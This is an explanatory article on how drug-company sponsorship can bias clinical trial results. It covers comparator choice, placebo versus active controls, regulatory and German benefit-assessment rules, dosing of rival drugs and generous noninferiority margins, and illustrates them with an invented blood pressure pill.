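A gap like the one in the Cochrane review can occur alongside a ratio of 0.95 even when all the trials address the same question. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 patients in the control group relapse. In independent trials the treatment has an odds ratio of 0.80, so about 167 of every 1,000 treated patients relapse. In company trials the odds ratio is 5% lower, at 0.76, so about 160 relapse, only 7 fewer. But if each trial has 1,000 patients per arm, about 65% of the company trials will find a statistically significant benefit, compared with about 49% of the independent trials, which makes a positive result about a third more common in company trials.

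This happens because a typical trial in the example falls close to the threshold for significance, so a slight exaggeration moves many trials past it. If the trials were so large that nearly all of them succeeded anyway, the same exaggeration would hardly change the number of positive results.

Companies can also get more positive trials without exaggerating a drug's benefit, by running larger trials. Exemplin's trial against placebo has a 90% chance of success with 190 patients per arm and about a 70% chance with 110, though both sizes would estimate the same benefit on average. If companies ran the larger trials and universities the smaller ones, companies would succeed 1.29 times as often, slightly more than the Cochrane ratio for results.

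A trial's conclusions also depend on how its authors choose to describe the results. In the Cochrane review, results and conclusions agreed less often in company-sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Two trials with identical data could therefore be counted differently in a tally of favourable conclusions if one team described its results more generously.

A ratio near 1 can still do harm. At COMFIT's preliminary 0.90, about 153 treated patients in the relapse example would relapse instead of 167. The treatment would seem to prevent 47 relapses per 1,000 patients when it really prevents 33. That difference could easily change whether a health service thinks the treatment is worth its price.

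### Recent trials

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most-cited trials from those years. Companies had helped to fund 409 of them, and 364 of the 409 (89%) reached conclusions that favoured the company's product. A trial counted as favourable even if its conclusion favoured the product for only one subgroup of patients. There is no matching figure for trials without company funding. Doctors may also cite a trial because it found something that worked, so one would expect a high success rate in any list of the most-cited trials. Siena and colleagues say that their results do not necessarily prove bias.

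Their comparison among the company-funded trials is more informative, with conclusions favouring the product in 92% of trials that only companies funded and 80% of those with mixed funding. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (Ornelas, Pazini and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 82 company-funded trials of monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins used against cancer and many other diseases. Conclusions favoured the drug in 81% of trials where the sponsor held the rights to the data and to publication, compared with 64% where it did not, though the gap could be due to chance in a sample this small.

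Both comparisons fit the idea that a company's control over a trial matters more than its funding. But companies may keep the tightest control over trials of their most promising drugs, and a trial with mixed funding may have begun with a university doctor who wanted to ask a harder question.

Some studies of single fields report no effect. In *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* (2026), Rufato, Prado and colleagues examined 430 trials of drugs for pain after wisdom tooth removal and found no significant association between sponsorship and positive results (p = 0.241). They take this as a sign that sponsored and unsponsored trials are about equally reliable.

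Their counts do not support such a strong conclusion. Results were statistically significant in 111 of 127 sponsored trials (87%) and 76 of 98 unsponsored ones (78%). The reported p-value comes from a test across four categories at once, including 180 trials with undisclosed funding. Comparing only the sponsored and unsponsored trials gives a risk ratio of 1.13, with an interval of roughly 0.99 to 1.28. That interval includes both no effect and the risk ratio of 1.27 in the Cochrane review.

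The gap in these trials, if real, need not come from exaggeration either. The median sponsored trial had 199 patients, compared with 60 for unsponsored trials. Sponsored trials also used placebo as the comparator more often (88% against 58%). Larger trials with a comparator that is easier to beat should produce statistically significant results more often, even when everyone reports them honestly.

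*The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* (2025), a study of how researchers plan their sample sizes, found positive results in 10 of 15 industry trials and 15 of 35 investigator-initiated ones. Chance could again explain the difference. More troubling, 31 of the 86 eligible trials had no available report of their main outcome, which is enough missing results to widen the gap or reverse it.

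### Three possible explanations

The gap could come from the way companies design their trials, from selective publication, or from companies choosing better drugs to test.

Lexchin and colleagues found two studies in which company-funded research was less likely to be published than other research. Neither study had checked whether the unpublished research was mainly unfavourable.

Lexchin and colleagues doubted that companies pick better drugs, because the evidence they had seen suggested that researchers cannot predict a trial's result. But a company needs only to choose somewhat better than a university does, not to predict every result.

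More than one of these explanations could be true at once, and counting favourable trials cannot separate them. Lisa Bero, who worked on both the 2003 and the 2017 reviews, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that studies of this kind show that funding bias exists, but not how it comes about. To find out, researchers have to examine the design choices or compare trials of the same drug with different sponsors. The economist Tamar Oostrom has used an approach close to the second, according to Drug Discovery News.

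## Who decides whether a new drug is tested against placebo or an existing drug?

A trial against placebo shows whether a new drug works at all, while a trial against an existing drug shows whether the new one is worth using instead. Exemplin, the invented blood pressure pill, beats placebo by 5 points but the standard pill by only 1, so its maker would rather test it against placebo. The company can usually do so, because regulators seldom insist on a comparison with an existing drug, and payers, who do want one, see the trial only after it has ended. There are also good scientific reasons to use placebo, so choosing it is weak evidence of a company's motives.

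### The scientific case for placebo

In 2000 regulators from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on a guideline, which the FDA published as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). Its central concept is *assay sensitivity*, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

Trials lose this ability when patients forget their tablets, get better on their own, or turn out not to have the disease. Suppose patients in exemplin's placebo trial take only a quarter of their tablets, and the drug's effect shrinks in proportion. The benefit drops from 5 points to a little over 1, and the trial will probably fail. The company would then lose an approval its drug deserved, so it has a strong incentive to run the trial well.

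Now suppose that exemplin is inert, and the company runs a noninferiority trial against the standard pill with a margin of 2 points. If patients take all their tablets, the standard pill beats exemplin by 4 points and exemplin fails. If they take only a quarter of them, the gap shrinks to 1 point, and a large enough trial will probably find exemplin noninferior even though it is inert. Careless conduct, which hurt the company in the first trial, helps it in this one. FDA's E10 guideline points out limits to this. Errors that merely add noise make noninferiority harder to show, and a company that thinks its drug is better than the comparator will want a careful trial.

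Without a placebo arm, the evidence that the standard pill had its usual effect has to come from old trials, which for some diseases are not reliable enough. The guideline lists depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions in which drugs that work often fail to beat placebo, even in well-run trials. Matching an old antidepressant is therefore weak evidence that a new one works. Old trials can also go out of date. Giving heart attack patients placebo instead of a clot-dissolving drug would be unethical, but choosing a credible noninferiority margin for a comparison with that drug would also be difficult. Doctors now reopen arteries by other means too, which may have changed how much the clot-dissolving drugs add.

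Placebo trials also need fewer patients (190 per arm for exemplin, compared with 4,700 in a trial against the standard pill), and they make side effects easier to interpret. If 8% of patients get headaches on exemplin and 8% on the standard pill, both drugs might cause headaches or neither might. If only 3% got headaches on placebo, that would suggest that both drugs cause them.

### The case against it

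The ethical objection to placebo trials is that patients in the placebo group go without a treatment that works. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main international statement of research ethics, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, with two exceptions. They may use placebo if no proven treatment exists. They may also use placebo, or a treatment other than the best proven one, if there are compelling scientific reasons and missing the best proven treatment does not put patients at additional risk of serious or irreversible harm.

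The 2000 version of the Declaration of Helsinki was stricter. EMA's *EMEA position statement on the use of placebo in clinical trials* said that, read strictly, it appeared to rule out placebo whenever an authorised treatment existed. The current version is close to the E10 guideline, under which placebo is generally inappropriate where an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm, but generally acceptable where informed volunteers risk only discomfort. By that standard, exemplin's maker could run a short placebo trial in people with mild high blood pressure and no organ damage, but probably not a long trial or one in sicker patients.

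This rule protects patients, but the guideline acknowledges that it also pushes placebo trials towards milder disease and short-term outcomes. A company that would have preferred such trials anyway can justify them on ethical grounds.

Doctors and patients may also refuse to take part in a placebo trial, and patients who feel no better may guess they are on placebo and leave. Above all, a placebo trial gives doctors little help in choosing between drugs. They cannot reliably compare exemplin's result with the result of an old trial of the standard pill, because the patients and conditions may have differed. Many doctors may not realise that this information is missing. LSE's *Do new drugs work?* cites a national survey in which almost three-quarters of US clinicians believed that FDA approval meant a drug was at least comparable to approved alternatives.

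Several designs keep the scientific advantages of placebo and avoid some of its drawbacks. In an *add-on trial*, everyone receives standard treatment plus either the new drug or placebo, assigned at random. Researchers often test cancer, epilepsy and heart failure drugs this way. In a *randomised withdrawal trial*, everyone first takes the new drug, and then some switch to placebo, so nobody has to spend long on placebo while getting worse.

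A *three-arm trial* includes the new drug, an existing drug and placebo. If the existing drug beats placebo, the trial had assay sensitivity, but it may still not provide a useful comparison of the two drugs. With 190 patients per arm, exemplin's trial would probably show that both drugs beat placebo but miss the difference between them. *A New Approach to Psychiatric Drug Approval in Europe* makes this criticism of real three-arm trials submitted to EMA, and proposes that the agency require proof that the new drug is noninferior to the existing drug as well as superior to placebo.

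### What the regulators require

US law does not require a new drug to be more effective than existing ones. FDA said in its *Statement Regarding the Demonstrations of Effectiveness of Human Drug Products and Devices* (1995) that it did not necessarily require a comparison with them either. It made an exception for diseases that are life-threatening or can cause irreversible harm, and for contagious diseases that seriously endanger others. A new drug for these diseases must be as effective as approved alternatives, unless it is for patients who cannot take the alternative or do not respond to it. For example, FDA approved atovaquone for people who could not tolerate the standard drug for an AIDS-related pneumonia, although atovaquone had proved less effective in a broader population.

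FDA now asks for somewhat more when a company relies on one pivotal trial. Under its 2026 draft guidance, a single "highly persuasive" trial would typically have a control arm that reflects the current standard of care. This partly answers the complaint that manufacturers compare new drugs with obsolete ones, but it is only a recommendation, and the same draft treats superiority to placebo as generally strong evidence. A trial that adds either the new drug or a placebo to standard care would seem to meet both criteria.

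Proposals to require comparative trials in the United States resurface whenever Congress renews the law on the fees that companies pay FDA, according to AEI, a think tank whose columnist opposed the idea. In the debate before the 2012 renewal, companies objected that an extra comparative arm would add to the already high cost of developing drugs, according to The Health Care Blog's *FDA should add a comparative effectiveness arm to final trials* (2011).

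European law also leaves the choice open. A directive calls for trials, as appropriate, "versus placebo and versus an established medicinal product of proven therapeutic value". But a new drug does not need to be as good as existing ones to win approval. EMA's draft *Reflection paper on the need for active control in therapeutic areas* (2010) gives two reasons: different medicines suit different people, and approval is not meant to determine what doctors prescribe.

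EMA's paper calls three-arm trials, which compare a new drug with both placebo and an existing drug, the scientific gold standard where they are feasible. Companies should include placebo wherever it is ethical and feasible, and would have to explain in detail if they left it out. EMA decides case by case whether they must also include an existing drug. It considers this particularly important if a weaker drug could lead to lasting harm, or if the new drug may have serious side effects. The Declaration of Helsinki instead requires researchers to justify using placebo when a proven treatment exists. The Medicines in Europe Forum (2011), together with health insurers and independent drug bulletins, rejected EMA's proposal as "completely unacceptable", partly on these ethical grounds.

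A company can therefore satisfy EMA without learning how its drug compares with others. *The evidence base for psychotropic drugs approved by the European Medicines Agency* examined the agency's public assessment reports and found that 21 of 26 approvals had no evidence that the new drug was better than an existing one. In nine of the 21, the trials included an existing drug only to check that they could detect an effective treatment, and the reports did not compare it with the new drug. Another nine had no trial testing whether the new drug was better than an existing one, and in the remaining three the new drug had failed to beat the existing drug.

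The EU is about to try rewarding companies for running comparative trials. The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026) reported that the European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of the EU's medicines rules in November 2026. *EU Pharma Package* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the compromise behind the reform, explains that it cuts one year from the period in which generic copies cannot go on sale. A company with a new active substance can earn the year back by running comparative trials, if it also meets conditions such as applying early for EU approval. A drug that addresses an unmet medical need can earn the year back without comparative trials.

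According to Penningtons' *The EU pharma package*, the draft directive requires the trials to use a "relevant and evidence based comparator" in line with EMA's scientific guidance. At $41,000 per participant, adding a third arm of 190 patients to exemplin's trial would cost about $8 million, far less than the value of a year's sales of a successful drug. If the guidance allowed so small an arm, companies could earn the extra year with a comparison that was unlikely to show which drug was better.

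### How Germany fixes the comparator

Payers have more reason than regulators to ask whether a new drug is better than a cheap old one. Germany has one of the most explicit procedures for making this comparison, which it introduced in 2011.

1. After approval, the company launches the drug and sets its own price for the first six months.
2. The Federal Joint Committee, known as the G-BA, divides the approved use into patient groups, for instance by age, mutation or previous treatment. It names the appropriate comparator for each group.
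3. The company submits its evidence against that comparator. If the G-BA has named several alternatives, the company may choose one.
4. A separate institute, IQWiG, checks whether the trials used the right comparator and assesses the drug's added benefit.
5. The company and the payers negotiate a price based on that benefit. If comparative data are missing, the price should be lower.

*Requirements for benefit assessment in Germany and England* sets out the legal criteria by which the G-BA chooses the comparator. The comparator must be an appropriate therapy according to accepted medical knowledge, and preferably one proven in trials and in practice. A comparator drug must normally be authorised for the disease, and a non-drug treatment must be covered by public health insurance. The comparator can also be supportive care or watchful waiting. If no trial directly compares the new drug with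 the comparator, the company may submit an indirect comparison, for example one based on separate trials of each treatment against placebo. But IQWiG accepts indirect comparisons only under strict conditions, according to *Relevance of indirect comparisons in the German early benefit assessment*.

The procedure's weakness is that the G-BA usually names the comparator years after the pivotal trial has begun. Companies can ask for its advice earlier, but neither side has to follow it.

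*Early benefit assessment (EBA) in Germany* lists several mismatches from the first 18 months. The maker of fampridine, a multiple sclerosis drug, had tested it against placebo, while the G-BA wanted a comparison with physiotherapy. Ticagrelor, which prevents blood clots, had been tested against clopidogrel plus aspirin, but for two groups of patients the G-BA chose prasugrel plus aspirin or aspirin alone. The ticagrelor case looks more like a disagreement about the right comparison than a company avoiding a hard test.

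*Benefit assessment in Germany* examined 164 assessments and found that in 67 of them (41%) the company did not follow the G-BA's choice of comparator. It is not clear that companies lost money by doing this. The study's figures imply an average price discount of about 21% for drugs whose companies did not follow the G-BA's choice and 24% for the others, although the two groups of drugs may have differed in other ways.

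Since January 2025, EU countries have also carried out *joint clinical assessments*, under Regulation 2021/2282. These began with cancer drugs and with gene, cell and tissue therapies. Drugs for rare diseases will follow in 2028 and all other new drugs in 2030. Each country specifies the patients, treatment, comparator and outcomes it wants assessed, and the assessors combine these requests into one list. If German doctors use one pill and Spanish doctors another, the list can include both, even if the company's trial included neither. The joint report describes the evidence, and each country still judges the added benefit for itself. Countries settle the list while EMA is reviewing the drug, usually after the pivotal trial has ended. A company can ask for joint advice while planning the trial, but, as in Germany, the advice is not binding.

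### How often the trials match

The most thorough recent count relies on the German decisions. *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials* (Glaus, Herrle and colleagues, 2026) examined 321 uses of new drugs that the EMA approved between 2011 and 2024. Trials had tested the drug against the comparator that the G-BA considered appropriate for at least one patient group in 58% of these uses, and for every group in only 36%.

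| | Approved 2011–2012 | Approved 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate comparator for at least one group | 78% | 39% |
| Only other comparators | 19% | 36% |
| No comparator (single-arm trials) | 3% | 25% |

The fall in the first row is statistically clear, even after adjusting for the type of disease and the approval route. The rise in single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the new drug, is also statistically clear. The rise in the middle row could be due to chance, since each column covers fewer than 40 approvals.

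These figures make companies look better than they should in some respects, because Glaus and colleagues counted the best trial where there were several and did not check whether the comparator was given correctly. But a mismatch with the G-BA does not prove that a trial was bad. Regulators sometimes have good reasons to accept single-arm trials, which supported 68% of conditional approvals but only 7% of standard ones. EMA grants conditional approvals on less complete data. The count also leaves out many drugs that the G-BA did not assess in this way, especially for rare diseases.

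Payment rules in one country, Germany, do not seem to have been enough to keep comparisons with existing drugs from becoming rarer. That doesn't show that the rules failed to improve trials or made them worse. Companies had mostly designed their trials for drugs approved in 2011 and 2012 before the rules existed, and nobody knows what would have happened without the rules.

Older American figures were not much better. Medical Xpress' *Many new drugs did not have comparative effectiveness information available* (2011) describes a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in the 2000s. About half had data comparing them with other treatments at the time of approval, or about two-thirds where alternatives existed. The study counted these data whether or not the comparator was the right one, so its figures are not directly comparable with the German ones.

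### Cancer trials with substandard control arms

Testing a new drug against an outdated one is harder to defend than testing it against placebo, because it makes the new drug look better without placebo's scientific advantages. Most of the research on this concerns cancer. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, a study of trials in China, cites an analysis of FDA's cancer approvals between 2013 and 2018. In 16 of 97 approvals (17%), the supporting trials had a suboptimal control, meaning one that no relevant guideline recommended or that earlier research had shown to be inferior to an available treatment. The study also cites a review of American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in which 7 of 49 trials (14%) assigned patients to a control treatment although others had already been shown to work better.

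The problem looks much bigger by the standard of Germany's G-BA. Glaus and colleagues found an appropriate comparator for at least one patient group in only 52% of cancer approvals, and in 1 of 14 lymphoma approvals. But they counted single-arm trials as lacking an appropriate comparator, and doctors elsewhere may accept a comparator that the G-BA rejects.

All eight prostate cancer drugs in the German count passed, but *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a 2026 review, criticises the placebo arms in trials of two prostate cancer drugs, abiraterone and enzalutamide. It calls placebo debatable for patients whose cancer had progressed after chemotherapy, because modestly effective treatments were available, and inappropriate for those who had not yet had chemotherapy. In the trial of enzalutamide after chemotherapy, at least 61%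 of the placebo group received another treatment once their disease progressed. The review suggests that letting doctors choose the control treatment might have better matched real practice, and that the trials probably overstated how much the drugs extended life.

Companies' best defence is that the standard of care can change during a trial. Suppose a cancer trial begins in 2018 and reports in 2023, and a better treatment arrives in 2020. The control treatment is then obsolete by the time the regulator judges the trial, even though it was the best available when the company chose it. Glaus and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. If new treatments have been arriving faster, this could explain part of the decline they found. Standards also differ between countries, so a company running a single trial across 20 countries may be unable to find a comparator that every payer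 accepts. Buying a competitor's latest drug for thousands of patients can also be expensive.

Comparing the date a trial began with the date a better treatment became standard could show whether the company chose a weaker control for convenience. If the better treatment became standard only after the trial began, the company may have chosen in good faith, although it still had to decide whether to change the control arm or let patients switch. If the treatment was already standard in the countries where the company recruited, the company can't blame a changing standard for its choice. The myeloma review comes close to this test because it counted only trials that began assigning patients to the weaker treatment when better ones were already available.

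## How can a head-to-head trial favour one drug?

In a head-to-head trial, which compares two active drugs, a sponsor that picks the right rival drug can still give it at too low or too high a dose, raise the dose too slowly, or use a route by which the body hardly absorbs it. Randomisation and blinding do not prevent this, because everyone in the control group gets the same unsuitable treatment. A badly dosed rival drug is stronger evidence than a placebo control that the sponsor deliberately favoured its own product, though the sponsor may have made a mistake.

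### Giving the rival drug badly

Suppose the standard blood pressure pill lowers blood pressure by 9 points at its full dose and 7 points at half that dose. Exemplin, the invented pill, lowers it by 10 points, which is 1 more than the full dose and 3 more than the half dose. To have a 90% chance of detecting its advantage, the company would need about 4,700 patients per arm in a trial against the full dose, but only about 525 per arm against the half dose.

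Giving the rival drug at too high a dose makes its side effects look worse. If the standard pill makes 6% of patients dizzy at its full dose and 15% at double that dose, and exemplin makes 10% dizzy, then exemplin looks worse than the full dose but better than the double dose. If doubling the dose barely lowers blood pressure any further, exemplin's efficacy will compare almost as well with the double dose as with the full dose.

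*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) describes both problems in trials of the newer, "second-generation" drugs for schizophrenia. Studies in the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses cause more movement disorders without helping more. Several trials nevertheless allowed 10 or even 12 milligrams. Risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 milligrams in some of its own trials, while its competitors consistently used more. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, which ruled out 20, the most effective dose. Doses in clozapine trials often averaged less than 400 milligrams, even for patients whom other drugs had not helped, although doses of up to 600 or 900 had worked well in such patients.

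Some of these choices have innocent explanations. The earliest trials probably began before the evidence on risperidone's best dose was available. Many trials took their dose ranges from the rival manufacturer's package insert, which may be out of date but is a reasonable source.

How quickly the dose rises also matters. Patients have to start risperidone and clozapine at a low dose and build up, but they can start olanzapine at a full dose. If the standard blood pressure pill took six weeks to reach its full dose in an eight-week trial, patients would have had only two weeks at that dose by the final reading. Raising the dose faster might cause more side effects, so a faster schedule could also skew the comparison. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the rival manufacturer to propose the dose range and schedule for its own drug.

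Trials of fluconazole, Pfizer's drug against fungal infections, are a clear example of a rival drug being given by an unsuitable route. Johansen and Gøtzsche (1999), in *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents*, tried to combine the trials that compared fluconazole with an older drug, amphotericin B, in cancer patients with too few white blood cells. They found that 79% of the patients had been assigned to take amphotericin B by mouth, although the body absorbs it poorly that way and doctors did not regard it as an established treatment. In the trials that compared amphotericin B with placebo, 86% of patients were in trials that gave it into a vein.

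Three large trials, with 43% of the patients, also combined the results for amphotericin B with those for nystatin, a drug that does not work in such patients. Suppose that 10% of patients on amphotericin B, 20% on nystatin and 12% on fluconazole get an infection. If the amphotericin B and nystatin groups are the same size, their combined rate is 15%, and fluconazole looks better than the older drugs although it is worse than amphotericin B. Johansen and Gøtzsche asked the trial investigators and Pfizer for separate figures but did not get them. In the data they could analyse, fluconazole and the mostly oral amphotericin B had similar effects.

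A sponsor can also put the comparator drug at a disadvantage by leaving out the care that normally goes with it. In *Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole* (2006), Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche criticised a trial that compared a later Pfizer drug, voriconazole, with amphotericin B. The protocol did not require the fluids and salts that protect the kidneys from amphotericin B, or the drugs that make its infusions easier to tolerate. Patients stayed on voriconazole for 77 days on average and on amphotericin B for only 10. Amphotericin B is toxic, so some patients would probably have stopped early anyway, but the missing precautions make it impossible to know how many. Jørgensen and colleagues found no criticism of the trial's design in the 18 articles they examined that cited its main conclusions.

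### Unequal rules in cancer trials

Those antifungal trials are old, and critics picked them out because they looked bad. In *Dose modification rules and availability of growth factor support*, Olivier, Haslam and Prasad (2022) looked more systematically, examining 62 head-to-head trials behind the FDA's approvals of cancer drugs between 2009 and 2021. Many cancer patients cannot tolerate the starting dose, so the protocol sets how far doctors may reduce it before stopping the drug. It may also specify whether patients can have growth factors, which help the body replace white blood cells that chemotherapy destroys. Olivier and colleagues checked whether these rules were equally favourable to both arms.

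| Rules favoured | Trials |
|---|---|
| New drug | 34 (55%) |
| Control drug | 6 (10%) |
| Neither, or unclear | 22 (35%) |

A trial's rules on dose reductions and supportive drugs can favour one drug. In a liver cancer trial of lenvatinib against sorafenib, the rules allowed smaller dose reductions for lenvatinib than for sorafenib, and only patients on lenvatinib could have a third reduction. Doctors reduced the dose for nearly the same share of patients in each arm (37% and 38%), but patients received 88% of the planned lenvatinib dose and 83% of the planned sorafenib dose. In KEYNOTE-042, a lung cancer trial of pembrolizumab, patients on chemotherapy could not have preventive growth factors.

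If these imbalances were accidents, they should favour the control drug about as often as the new one. But they may have an innocent explanation, since the control drug is usually already approved and its label may restrict how doctors can adjust the dose. The sample also includes almost no independent trials for comparison, because companies paid for 59 of the 62.

Olivier and colleagues also did not measure how much the rules changed the results. In the trials with unequal dose rules, they found no significant difference between the arms in how many patients had their dose reduced or stopped the drug. That is mildly reassuring, but the lenvatinib trial shows that similar numbers of reductions can still leave patients with different doses.

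### How a generous margin hides a weaker drug

A company can also gain from a wide margin in a noninferiority trial. Suppose its new pill lowers blood pressure by 7.5 points, while the standard pill lowers it by 9 and placebo by 5. In a trial with 1,000 patients per arm, the company finds this 1.5-point shortfall, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. The pill would fail with a margin of 2 points, but with a margin of 3 it passes, and the company can call it noninferior.

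FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes this possibility among its examples of trial outcomes. The largest margin that makes sense is the standard drug's whole advantage over placebo, which is 4 points here. Ruling out a shortfall that large shows only that the new drug has some effect. FDA therefore usually expects a smaller margin, so that the new drug keeps a worthwhile part of the standard drug's benefit. Clinical judgment determines how large that part should be.

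Regulators often use noninferiority trials just to show that a drug works, though a doctor may take "noninferior" to mean "as good as". The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes the typical aim as showing that a drug beats placebo without giving anyone placebo, where doing so would be unethical. If losing the comparator's benefit could cause serious or lasting harm, the agency commonly expects companies to show that the drug keeps a set amount of that benefit.

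A wide margin is especially risky if the comparator's dose is too low. The table shows the inert pill's chance of passing against a half dose of the standard pill, with 1,000 patients per arm. The inert pill lowers blood pressure by 5 points, the same as placebo, and the half dose lowers it by 7.

| Margin | Weaker pill against the full dose | Inert pill against half the dose |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 96% | 85% |
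| 3 points | 61% | 32% |
| 2 points | 11% | 2.5% |

With a margin of 4 points, an inert pill would have a 2.5% chance of passing against the comparator's full dose. Halving that dose would raise the chance to 85%, because the company based the margin on old trials of the full dose.

Some real margins have been very generous. Heres and colleagues found two antipsychotic trials in which the new drug could pass by achieving just over 60% of the comparator's improvement in symptom scores, a threshold they called hardly acceptable. Patients on placebo often improve too, so a drug could meet such a threshold while barely beating placebo. The standard blood pressure pill lowers readings by 9 points and placebo lowers them by 5, so a new pill that had to achieve 60% of the standard pill's effect would need to lower them by only 5.4.

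### The same two drugs, with different winners

Heres and colleagues wanted to know why trials of the same antipsychotics contradicted each other. They searched the medical literature up to 2003 and a selection of conference reports up to early 2004, and found 42 reports of head-to-head trials, 33 of them with company funding. In the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, they replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and hid the doses. Two doctors who did not know who had funded the trials then judged which drug each abstract favoured.

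The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%). The two doctors agreed on the winner every time. Peer review made no visible difference, since the sponsor's drug won in 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts. When different companies had tested the same pair of drugs, their conclusions tended to conflict. For instance, trials of olanzapine against risperidone tended to favour olanzapine when its maker, Lilly, paid for them and risperidone when Janssen did.

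Skill at picking better drugs to test cannot explain why each company's drug wins in the company's own trials, because olanzapine cannot be both better and worse than risperidone in the same kind of patient. Selective publication could still explain it, if each company published only the trials its drug won. Selective writing could too, if each company's abstracts stressed the outcomes on which its drug did best.

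Heres and colleagues looked for causes by reading the full reports. Besides problems with doses and margins, they found reports that described the sponsor's good results in detail and mentioned the bad ones briefly or not at all. They cautioned that they had not proved any of these problems changed a result. Even where a trial had excluded risperidone's recommended 4-milligram dose, only repeating the trial with that dose could show whether the exclusion mattered. They considered most of the problems subtle and did not think sponsors had set out to mislead. The two researchers who searched for these biases knew who had sponsored each trial, which may have made them quicker to see some.

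A larger analysis suggests that the trials' data were less one-sided than their abstracts. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009), from a team that had also worked on the earlier study, combined 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants. Companies were the main sponsors of 49 of the trials. The researchers decided in advance which outcomes to extract, so the companies' choices about which results to emphasise did not affect the analysis.

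They found no significant effect of sponsorship, with one exception, and leaving out the company-sponsored trials did not change the results. Some companies' trials favoured a competitor's drug. In two trials sponsored by the maker of aripiprazole, olanzapine reduced symptoms by 5 points more than aripiprazole on a standard scale. Overall, olanzapine beat risperidone by only 1.9 points, across 2,404 patients. With a difference that small, chance will often put the weaker drug ahead in a single trial, and the abstract can then present the results in the sponsor's favour.

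The exception was clozapine against risperidone, where sponsorship shifted the result by 6.3 points in the expected direction. Dose also seemed to matter for this pair. Clozapine was no better than risperidone across all the trials, but it was 6.6 points better in the two where the average clozapine dose was above 400 milligrams. Five of the clozapine trials gave less than about 210 milligrams. There were too few trials to tell how much of the sponsorship effect came from the dose.

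The 2009 analysis therefore makes it unlikely that sponsors greatly distorted the efficacy data for this class of drugs as a whole. It provides less evidence about side effects, where too much risperidone would bias the comparison most. It also covers only blinded trials, because the team had found in earlier work that unblinded trials favoured the sponsor.

Older trials of arthritis painkillers show a similar gap between what the data supported and what the reports claimed. *A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (1994) covered 56 trials published between 1987 and 1990 with an acknowledged link to a manufacturer. The manufacturer's drug was comparable with its rival in 40 trials, better in 16 and worse in none. If the two drugs in each trial were equally good, each should win about half of the trials that have a winner, and the chance of the manufacturer's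 drug winning all 16 would be 1 in 65,536.

The data usually supported these claims of greater efficacy, so the favourable results did not come from wording alone. The data supported claims about safety less often. Reports of 22 trials named one drug as less toxic, and in 19 of these it was the manufacturer's. The data justified the claim in only 12 of the 22. Too few trials had no manufacturer involved to allow a comparison.

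### Do noninferiority trials ever fail?

Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, studied trials across drug classes. From a random half of the trial reports published in 2011, they selected 319 head-to-head trials with at least 100 participants. Companies funded 182 of the trials, and those 182 included 82% of all the participants.

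Most of the 319 trials compared products owned by different companies, but the two rival owners jointly funded the comparison in only three. In such a trial, each company has a reason to insist on the right dose of its own drug. In nearly all the others, nobody with a stake in the comparator helped fund the trial.

The new treatment succeeded in 83% of the company-funded trials and 59% of those with only nonprofit funding. Success meant a significant advantage on at least one main outcome or, in a noninferiority or equivalence trial, a result within the margin. After adjustment for design and sample size, the odds of success were 2.8 times as high with company funding (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 3.2 times as high with a noninferiority or equivalence design (1.5 to 6.6). The new treatment succeeded in 55 of the 57 company-funded trials that used those designs.

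Good noninferiority trials of good drugs would also have a high success rate. If a new drug is exactly as effective as its comparator, and the trial has 90% power, it will pass 90% of the time. Out of 57 such trials, about 51 would succeed on average, and 55 or more would succeed about 7% of the time. Flacco and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from convenient designs, and how much from better-run trials, better choices of drug or unpublished failures.

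Trials without company funding are a better benchmark, and in Flacco's sample only 20 of 28 noninferiority and equivalence trials without it succeeded (71%). But in a published reply, *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) went back to 175 noninferiority comparisons published between 1993 and 2009 and found no important difference by funder, and no clear sign that one was emerging over time. The new treatment succeeded in 145 of the comparisons (83%). They concluded that the design is very safe for anybody who wants a favourable result, and warned that companies and others may be tempted to use it where patients need to know which treatment is better.

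Their data come from an earlier paper, *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (2010), in which Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues asked whether such trials lead to the acceptance of drugs that are slightly worse than the old ones. On average they did not, as the risk of a bad outcome on the new treatment was 0.994 times the risk on the standard one (0.978 to 1.010). But the margins would have allowed much worse drugs to pass. The median margin was a risk ratio of 1.31, so if 100 of every 1,000 patients had a bad outcome on the standard treatment, a new one could pass once the trial had ruled out more than 131 bad outcomes per 1,000.

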